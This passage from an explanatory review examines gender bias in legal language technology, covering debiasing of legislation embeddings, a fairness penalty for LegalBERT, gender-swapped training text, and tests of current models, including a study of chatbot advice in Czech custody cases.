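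To measure bias, the researchers collected 57 words that relate to crime in at least one context and projected each onto the direction from "he" to "she". Some of the words are clearly criminal, such as "burglary" and "felony", but others are only loosely related to crime, such as "escape" and "complication". In Law2Vec, every word leaned male except "complication", which was barely female at 0.01. "Burglary" had the strongest lean, at -0.23. In the new embedding, the words were split fairly evenly between male and female.

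Sevim and colleagues thought the Supreme Court decisions were probably the main reason for the difference. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the decisions to their own corpus and retraining. They also gave no comparison with words unrelated to crime. If most of Law2Vec's vocabulary leans male, perhaps because "he" is much more common than "she", the crime words would lean male as well.

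Their comparison of countries is even weaker, because much of what they found could be noise. They concluded that British and Australian legislation associates crime with women, and that Canadian, European and Japanese legislation associates it with men. But their embeddings use 300 numbers per word, and at that size the largest of 57 cosines between random directions would typically be about 0.15. The largest projections they found in the five national and European embeddings were between 0.15 and 0.19. Words also lean toward different genders in different embeddings for no apparent reason. "Damage" leaned male in British and Canadian legislation (-0.13 and -0.16) and female in European legislation (0.15).

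Hard debiasing failed for Japan, because the corpus was too small to contain most of the necessary word pairs. In the other embeddings it reduced the projections of the crime words to about $10^{-8}$, which is the size of a computer's rounding error. The clusters hardly changed, as Sevim and colleagues reported:

| Embedding | Clusters that match the original lean, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Law2Vec | 97.9% | 97.9% |
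| New corpus | 100% | 99.8% |
| United Kingdom | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| European Union | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Canada | 100% | 100% |
| Australia | 99.9% | 97.1% |

The method had even less effect on these clusters than on those in Google News. However, the clusters may reflect more than gender. The researchers labelled each word as male or female by its projection alone. Older statutes often use "he" for everybody, so the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" could partly reflect the difference between older and newer drafting. If so, the "female" cluster would contain words typical of recent legislation. Reading the words in each cluster would be a quick way to check.

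Sevim and colleagues also tested debiasing on one downstream task, scoring the intensity of emotions in short texts. They trained a program to do this and gave it 8,640 template sentences that differed in whether they mentioned a man or a woman. Before debiasing, the average scores for men and women differed by no more than 0.03. Across six embeddings and four emotions, debiasing narrowed the difference in 15 of the 24 comparisons, widened it in 2 and left its size unchanged in 7. This is mildly encouraging, but the differences were already tiny, and the task has little to do with law.

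The researchers also tested whether debiasing made the embeddings less useful for legal prediction. They averaged the word vectors in each of several thousand cases from the European Court of Human Rights and trained classifiers to predict whether the court had found a violation. The classifiers were equally or almost equally accurate with debiased vectors. The test did not measure fairness, because the researchers did not compare results for men and women. Some applicants could also have received different predictions after debiasing, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can make mistakes in different cases.

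None of these experiments tests an occupation. Legislation also rarely names individual judges, so the new corpus would be the wrong one for testing whether the scarcity of women judges matters.

### A penalty during fine-tuning

Hard debiasing does not transfer easily to contextual models, where a word has no single vector to neutralise. Developers usually change how the model is trained instead. *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, for example, fine-tunes legal versions of BERT on text from the European Court of Human Rights to reduce the models' gender bias.

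El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, added a penalty to the fine-tuning of LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. Their program read the facts of a case from the same court and predicted which of ten human rights provisions the applicant had invoked. They trained it on 9,000 cases and tested it on 1,000 others.

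Their main penalty drew on a theory from psychology, the stereotype content model, which holds that stereotypes of social groups vary mainly in warmth and competence. The penalty uses 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive". Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(h_a,h_b)+0.5\bigr)$$

where *L*task measures errors in the predictions, *P* is the set of pairs in the current batch of text, *hₐ* and *h_b* are the contextual vectors of the two words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 adds 1.3 to the sum. The penalty disappears only when the cosine is -0.5 or lower, so training pushes the opposites apart.

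The researchers repeated the experiment with the same words paired at random, and again with 19 pairs of gender opposites such as "man" and "woman". They ran every version with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. With one seed, the warmth and competence penalty seemed to improve accuracy slightly, but on average across all five, it lowered accuracy slightly.

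The table gives the average gap between the gender groups in how often the program predicted a provision. El Kacemi and colleagues had decided in advance that only a reduction of at least 0.05 would matter in practice.

| Pairs in the penalty | Gap without the penalty | Gap with it | Change in F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and competence | 0.149 | 0.156 | -1.4 |
| The same words paired at random | 0.157 | 0.151 | -0.4 |
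| Gender opposites | 0.15 | 0.15 | -0.2 |

No penalty came close to that threshold. With the warmth and competence penalty, a second measure, which compares error rates, improved somewhat for gender but worsened for ethnicity. Both changes were within the normal variation between runs.

The penalty made explanations match the program's behaviour slightly less well. El Kacemi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. They kept only the top 5% of words, masked the rest, and measured how far the predicted probability moved. If the explanation is faithful, those words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. The average movement rose from 0.128 to 0.170 with the warmth and competence penalty and from 0.123 to 0.162 with random pairs, and it rose with every seed. A lawyer who relied on the highlighted words would therefore have a slightly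 worse guide to the prediction, without any gain in fairness. The researchers acknowledged that masking most of a document produces text unlike anything in training, so the measure itself may be unreliable. They did not report this measure for the gender opposites.

The result for gender is much less informative than it looks, because it compares cases whose text contains any of 40 male or female words, such as "he", "she" or "wife", with cases that contain none, rather than comparing women with men. The groups had 931 and 69 cases respectively. The smaller group probably involves companies and other organisations more often. A company can complain that a state took its property, but not that the police tortured it. With the first seed, the gaps were 0.32 for property and 0.22 for torture. Some of the disparity may therefore be correct, and removing that part would make the program worse.

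El Kacemi and colleagues recognised that the gender groups were badly unbalanced and gave more weight to ethnicity, where the groups had 136 and 864 cases. The penalty made no clear difference for ethnicity either. They chose the penalty's strength for accuracy rather than fairness, but none of the four strengths they tried reduced the average gap for gender.

The gender penalty also differs from hard debiasing in that it does not move "judge" or "nurse" to a point midway between "man" and "woman". It pushes "man" and "woman" apart, which if anything sharpens the distinction between them. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of penalty is not worth using, but it does not show whether LegalBERT treats women and men differently or whether neutralising occupations would help.

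### Changing the training text

Editing the text before training could prevent an association from forming. The date cut-offs that Matthews and colleagues tried are one such edit, and the career-family association survived them. Three other edits bear more directly on the scarcity argument:

| Edit | Does it address the scarcity of women judges? | Legal information at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add a copy of the corpus with the genders swapped | Yes, if it swaps names as well as pronouns | The link between pregnancy and women, and which sex an employer disadvantaged |
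| Replace personal names with a placeholder | Partly, because pronouns and "Mr. Justice" remain | Names that have come to stand for a case or a rule |
| Remove judges' names from headings and signatures | Only if few named judges remain elsewhere | The author of each opinion, unless the tool stores it separately |

Gender swapping is the most thorough. In the invented corpus of the first section, "nurse" occurred near "he" 40 times and near "she" 20 times. After adding a swapped copy, it occurs 60 times near each. The totals for "he" and "she" also become equal, at 50,000 each, so the PMI of "nurse" is the same with both words:

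$$\log_2\frac{60\times 2{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000\times 50{,}000}\approx 0.26$$

The same holds for "judge", whether its male association came from names, the generic "he" or the people in the courtroom. Swapping also removes the frequency imbalance that can make common words look male. It may still leave clusters of stereotyped words, since "nurse" and "receptionist" can share gender-neutral neighbours.

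But swapping also equalises associations that a legal tool needs. "Pregnancy" would be as close to "he" as to "she", so a search about a woman whose employer dismissed her might be less likely to find pregnancy cases. A developer could leave passages about pregnancy and similar topics unswapped, but would need to find them all. Swapping case names would also cause confusion, because lawyers cite *Bostock v. Clayton County* by that name whatever the gender of the parties.

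Masking names also risks removing legal meaning. "Bostock" is a man's surname, but in opinions since 2020 it also stands for a rule about discrimination at work, and an embedding can encode that meaning from the words around it. Masking would therefore have to leave citations intact. Masking pronouns and words such as "man" would do more damage. In *Bostock*, the court reasoned that an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, treats him differently because of his sex. Making every person neutral would remove that comparison, while consistently swapping male and female terms would at least preserve the argument.

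Removing judges' names from headings and signatures costs the least, because a database can record who wrote an opinion. Unfortunately, it may also achieve the least. In the third section's invented corpus, "judge" occurred near 123 women's names and 877 men's, and women were 30% of all named people. Suppose the edit removes two-thirds of these mentions, in equal proportions for men and women. That leaves 41 women and 292 men, and the PMI gap is

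$$\ln\frac{41/292}{29{,}918/69{,}415}\approx -1.12$$

The gap is the same as before the edit because PMI compares proportions. Deleting most of the evidence only makes the estimate less certain. To remove the association, software would have to delete nearly every judge's name, including those in the body of the opinion, or change some of the names so that the proportions match.

The evidence for swapping and masking comes from Zhao and colleagues' coreference experiments on general text. They changed the labelled examples for one task but did not retrain an embedding on swapped text. Matthews and colleagues, Sevim and colleagues, and El Kacemi and colleagues did not try any of the three edits on legal text.

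A legal tool can use different vectors for different tasks. Its coreference program could use an embedding in which "judge", "clerk" and "attorney" are gender-neutral, while its search engine could keep the original vectors, which link pregnancy with women.

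## Do current language models carry the association into legal work?

Newer language models still associate jobs with gender, but the association no longer always favours men. In some tests, models overrepresent women relative to employment figures or give women higher scores. Most of these tests involve hiring or invented stories, so they are only indirect evidence about judges and lawyers.

The answer also depends on the kind of model, and one legal research tool can combine several. Its search engine may use a model that turns whole passages into vectors, while a chatbot writes the answer. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, point out that search and classification still rely on encoders, the family of contextual models that includes BERT. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, describe a two-tier market in which most people use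 general-purpose chatbots and a few have specialised legal models with extra safeguards. A result for a chatbot may therefore not apply to a specialised tool.

### When the text states a person's gender

Unlike a static embedding, a contextual model can adjust its vector for "judge" when the sentence contains a word such as "her". In "the judge put on a coat", nothing indicates gender, so the model relies on what it learned in training.

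Researchers often measure this default with templates. BERT learns by filling in blanks, so they can hide the pronoun in "he is a judge" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "he" and "she". Klein and colleagues describe a common version of the measure, which Kurita and colleagues proposed in 2019. It corrects for the model's general preference by also hiding the job:

$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{judge})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{job hidden})}-\ln\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{judge})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{job hidden})}$$

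Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20 when the job is "judge", and 0.50 and 0.25 when the job is hidden. The score is ln(0.60/0.50) - ln(0.20/0.25), or about 0.41. Including "judge" raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from two to three. Like PMI, the score measures only the part of the preference that comes from the occupation word.

Klein and colleagues tested whether an explicit statement of gender overrides the default. They trained a small BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. They then trained a classifier that separated the vectors of male and female words, such as "king" and "queen", with over 92% accuracy. Finally, they put job words into short sentences such as "the woman is a plumber" and checked whether the classifier assigned the job's vector to the subject's gender.

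Many Dutch job titles have a female form with its own ending and a form that speakers use for everyone. The table shows how often the vector matched the subject's gender.

| Subject and job word | Most workers in the job share the subject's gender | Most do not |
|---|---|---|
| Man, neutral form | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, female form | 97% | 83% |
| Woman, neutral form | 60% | 9% |

When a sentence used the neutral form for a woman in a mostly male job, the job's vector was on the female side only 9% of the time. English has no female form of "judge", so the bottom row is the closest comparison for English legal text.

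That row is still a poor guide to how a modern legal tool would behave. The model was trained on far less text than commercial models are, and the neutral Dutch forms were historically male. The paper's formula also omits the classifier's cut-off. If the cut-off was not close to zero, it would have shifted every job word towards one gender. That could explain some of the male default, but not the differences between jobs.

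A more basic limitation is that Klein and colleagues looked only at the vector for the job. A program that processes the sentence could still use the vector for "woman" to answer correctly that the plumber is a woman. The experiment gives reason to doubt that context always corrects a stereotype, but it did not test a finished system.

### Crime words in legal BERT models

In *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç (2024) measured gender bias in BERT models for legal applications by inserting crime words from an FBI database into template sentences. Sevim (2023), in *Analysis of gender bias in legal texts using natural language processing methods*, presented the work as the second stage of a project that began with static embeddings of legislation. This probably explains why the work deals with crimes rather than jobs.

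To reduce the bias, Bozdağ and colleagues fine-tuned the legal models on text from the European Court of Human Rights. Because fine-tuning can damage what a model has learned, they also tested the debiased models on LexGLUE, a set of legal language tasks. This is a sensible way to check whether debiasing has harmed a model's performance, but a good overall score does not establish that the model treats men and women alike.

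They also proposed a penalty that lowers a model's performance score according to its gender bias, which would stop a biased model from ranking first on accuracy alone. But a model can improve any combined score by becoming more accurate while staying just as biased, so a buyer would need to see the accuracy and bias figures separately.

A model could associate "burglary" with men but "judge" with neither gender, or the reverse. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) argues that existing methods often neglect bias about professions and proposes a measure for it. Such a measure would be better than crime words for testing whether a model associates "judge" with a gender.

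### Models that encode whole passages

Search engines increasingly use embedding models that produce a vector for a whole query or passage instead of a single word. De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025) explain the two main designs in *Unified Work Embeddings*. A bi-encoder processes the query and each document separately, so a search engine can store the document vectors in advance, then encode only the query and find the closest stored vectors. A cross-encoder processes the query and a document together, which can improve accuracy, but it has to process every document again for each new query.

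A collection of millions of opinions is too large for a cross-encoder to read in full for each search, so a bi-encoder is the practical choice, at least for producing a shortlist. A bi-encoder uses context within a passage, but it computes the passage's vector once, before anyone searches. If gender has slightly affected that vector, the effect carries into every later search.

Recent passage models contain gender associations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied WEAT to two of them, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. They compared 20 job postings written in "agentic" language (such as "competitive" and "decisive") with 20 in "communal" language (such as "collaborative" and "supportive"), measuring how close each posting was to the male and female word lists from Caliskan and colleagues.

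The agentic postings were closer to the male words in every comparison, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. For job titles alone, such as "Regional Director" and "Patient Care Coordinator", the effect size was 1.42 with Gemma and 1.45 with Qwen3. For full descriptions, it was 1.01 with Gemma. The standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.32 for two groups of 20, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

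The researchers built the postings from words that earlier work had identified as masculine or feminine in job advertisements. The gap between the two sets of postings confirms that the new models reproduce a known stereotype, but it might be smaller in an ordinary selection of jobs. The effect size also cannot show whether the association is weaker than in word2vec, because it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

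De Lange and colleagues studied how a general model's gender associations change when a company adapts it to a specialised field. They trained MPNet, an encoder with 109 million parameters, to match jobs with skills. They measured its gender associations before and after this training with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), a version of WEAT that uses short sentences such as "The sons are there."

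| Association with male and female sentences | *d*, MPNet | *d*, after training on jobs and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Engineering and arts job titles | 1.160 | 1.570 |

Training on work-related language did not change the career-family association but strengthened the one for job titles. Part of that increase could have come from a change in how the new model computes similarity. The training itself probably contributed too, because a variant that computed similarity the same way as MPNet scored 1.508.

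The career-family effect is much smaller than the 1.75 that Matthews and colleagues found in court opinions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the smaller one comes from sentences that use words such as "sons" and "girls", while the larger one comes from first names. Matthews and colleagues also found weaker effects when they did not use names.

A legal publisher that fine-tunes a general embedding model on opinions should therefore not expect the gender association to disappear by itself. The association may persist without changing search results. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding-based CV search in 2024 and found that it favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi. This is good evidence that names can affect which documents a search returns. The effect may be weaker in legal search, because opinions are long and most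 of their words have nothing to do with anyone's identity.

### More women, but the same stereotypes

After learning from raw text, chatbots go through several further stages of training that can change how they write about men and women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows this process in OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage.

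They asked each copy to write stories about fictional workers in 15 jobs, without specifying gender, and collected 9,600. Another model, flan-t5-xl, labelled each story's main character as male, female or neither. Its labels were right 90.5% of the time on separate stories in which the researchers had specified the gender.

Female characters were more likely at every later stage than in the original model. The researchers reported the increase as an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of a female character rose. The last two columns convert this ratio into percentages for two imaginary jobs.

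| Stage of training | Odds ratio | Job that began with 5% women | Job that began with 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 2.31 | 11% | 70% |
| Learning from preferred answers | 2.77 | 13% | 73% |
| Practising tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 14% | 76% |

OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest for all but the most male-dominated jobs. But the differences between jobs were still very large. After adjustment for the stage of training, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter.

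A model can therefore have a female default and still hold occupational stereotypes, which complicates the expectation that an old male bias will carry over into new software. The instruction data does not explain the shift to a female default, because female words were only 7.7% more common there than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men.

None of the 15 jobs is in law, and similar professions give no clear indication of what the result for "judge" would be. Compared with artists, the odds of a woman were about the same for doctors (1.10 times), lower for professors (0.63) and much lower for engineers (0.23). A university degree doubled the odds, which might raise them for judges and lawyers, but that is a guess.

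The study also covers only one small model. The researchers chose the 15 jobs partly because the original model treated some mostly male jobs as female, although they saw a similar lean in nearly all of the 84 jobs they had considered. Other work gives the findings some support. Gadhia and colleagues report that Timoleon (2025) found a lean towards women in several models compared with Swiss employment figures. They also report that Thaler and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier OLMo model and found that instruction training reduced the imbalance between men and women but left the stereotypes in place.

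Older evidence on pronouns points the other way. Gadhia and colleagues report that in 2023, Kotek and colleagues gave language models ambiguous sentences about people in different jobs, and the models' choices about whom a pronoun referred to exaggerated the gender imbalance in the American workforce. Models can respond differently when choosing between two people than when inventing a character, and a legal tool has to make the first kind of choice to work out who "she" is.

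### Scores that favour women

Tests of hiring also give mixed results. Besides the embedding models, Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small chat models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each model played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates differed only in gender.

| Candidate | Average score, agentic postings | Average score, communal postings |
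|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Women scored 0.13 points lower than men for agentic postings and 0.42 points higher for communal ones. Averaged over both kinds of posting, women scored slightly higher than men. The researchers described women's lower score in agentic postings as a penalty, and it is a clear drop from their score in communal postings. But the models seem to have matched women with supportive jobs more than they lowered women's scores in general.

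The main tests also compared the two kinds of posting separately for women and for men. The change was statistically significant for women but not for men. This does not show that the two changes differed significantly.

Job titles produced some of the largest WEAT effects in the study, yet when the chat models were given only the titles, the wording made no significant difference to their recommendations. The embedding models and chat models were different, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but they are another reason not to treat a large WEAT effect as a measure of harm.

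Some larger commercial models have also favoured women. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2024 test of CV ranking by Wang and colleagues, in which the models consistently preferred female candidates across several industries. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 study of more than 360,000 randomised CVs by An and colleagues, in which models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored Black men lower and Black women higher. Averaging the scores by gender alone would have hidden part of this pattern.

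A model can produce equal outputs and still have an internal association. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examined two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. The study compared the models' internal numbers for statements by experts and by beginners, and treated the difference as a direction for expertise. It then asked the models professional questions with added remarks such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer."

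The internal expertise score sometimes varied with a user's background even when the answers were equally complex. Pushing the internal numbers along the expertise direction also changed decisions in a hiring task. In Llama 3 8B, a push towards "beginner" lowered the share of candidates the model would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. The direction can therefore affect output, but the artificial push may have been far larger than any difference due to a person's background.

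For gender in particular, the evidence that these models associate women with lower competence is weak. Fuentes and Mueller include gender among the attributes that affect the expertise score, but they report no significant gender differences in the caption to their main comparison. Their experiment is still a good reason to examine models internally as well as through their answers.

### Defendants and divorcing parents

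Two studies from 2026 come closer to legal work. *The biased co counsel* examined defence arguments that an AI system wrote for criminal cases. The system treated the defendant as a man by default. In describing defendants' motives, it also tended to present women as vulnerable in their relationships, men as calculating opportunists and trans women as followers of an ideological agenda.

The male default could reflect who usually faces criminal charges. The motives are harder to defend, because a lawyer should base a client's motive on the evidence. A draft built on a stereotype could lead a lawyer to overlook a better argument, although a lawyer who knows the client has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

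People who use a chatbot instead of a lawyer have less protection. Harašta and colleagues wrote a realistic divorce case under Czech law and asked four models (Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano) what share of the children's time each parent should have. The parents were named Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other.

The researchers then added one of nine problems to one of the parents:

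- clinical depression
- intravenous drug use
- heavy drinking
- hidden debts
- excessive gaming
- physical harm to the children
- violence against the other parent
- strict control of the children's social contacts
- moving the children to Prague without the other parent's consent

Each model answered every combination 20 times. Of the 2,880 answers, 2,494 contained a usable figure.

Eve corresponded to Parent2, who had taken parental leave and earned less, so she and Adam differed in more than name. The table gives the average share of time for the parent with the problem. To estimate the effect of the names, the last column subtracts the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 from the gap between Eve and Adam, using unrounded figures.

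| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap in Eve's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 14.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | -0.1 points |

Three of the models gave Eve more time than the neutral version would predict. Llama 3.3 did not, because its gap between Adam and Eve was the same as its gap between the unnamed parents. Even the neutral version may contain some gender bias, since a model could infer from the parental leave that Parent2 was the mother. In that case, the last column would understate the total effect of gender.

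The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is so large that it deserves a closer look:

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm to the children | 8.2% | 66.6% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Violence against the other parent | 27.3% | 67.9% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| Control of the children's contacts | 34.5% | 60.0% | 37.2% | 38.4% |
| Move to Prague | 29.1% | 70.0% | 34.4% | 65.0% |
| Intravenous drug use | 19.4% | 5.3% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

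If the figures are taken at face value, the model gave a mother who repeatedly hurt her children two-thirds of the children's time. A strong stereotype about mothers might explain this, but some answers may also have listed the two parents' shares in the wrong order. Reversing Eve's figures for violence against the other parent and for control gives 32.1% and 40.0%, close to the results for Parent2. Her figure for harm to the children also had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, which would fit a mixture of very low shares and reversed ones.

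This explanation is speculative, and it would not explain the gap for drug use, where Eve did worse than Adam. The researchers generally did not keep the full text of the models' answers, which makes a mix-up harder to rule out. They also reported no significance tests and called their results preliminary.

A chatbot that favours mothers could be reflecting Czech practice as well as a stereotype. Czech law is neutral between parents, but courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A chatbot that described this pattern would give a father useful information about his chances, but it would misstate the law if it recommended less time for him because he was a father.

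The models are also fairly old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were small, cheap versions even when new. The study is still the most direct evidence here that gendered names can change a chatbot's answer to a legal question. It does not test gender-occupation bias, because it varied the parents' names and behaviour but not their jobs. Its custody results therefore don't show whether a model would, for example, assume that the judge was a man.
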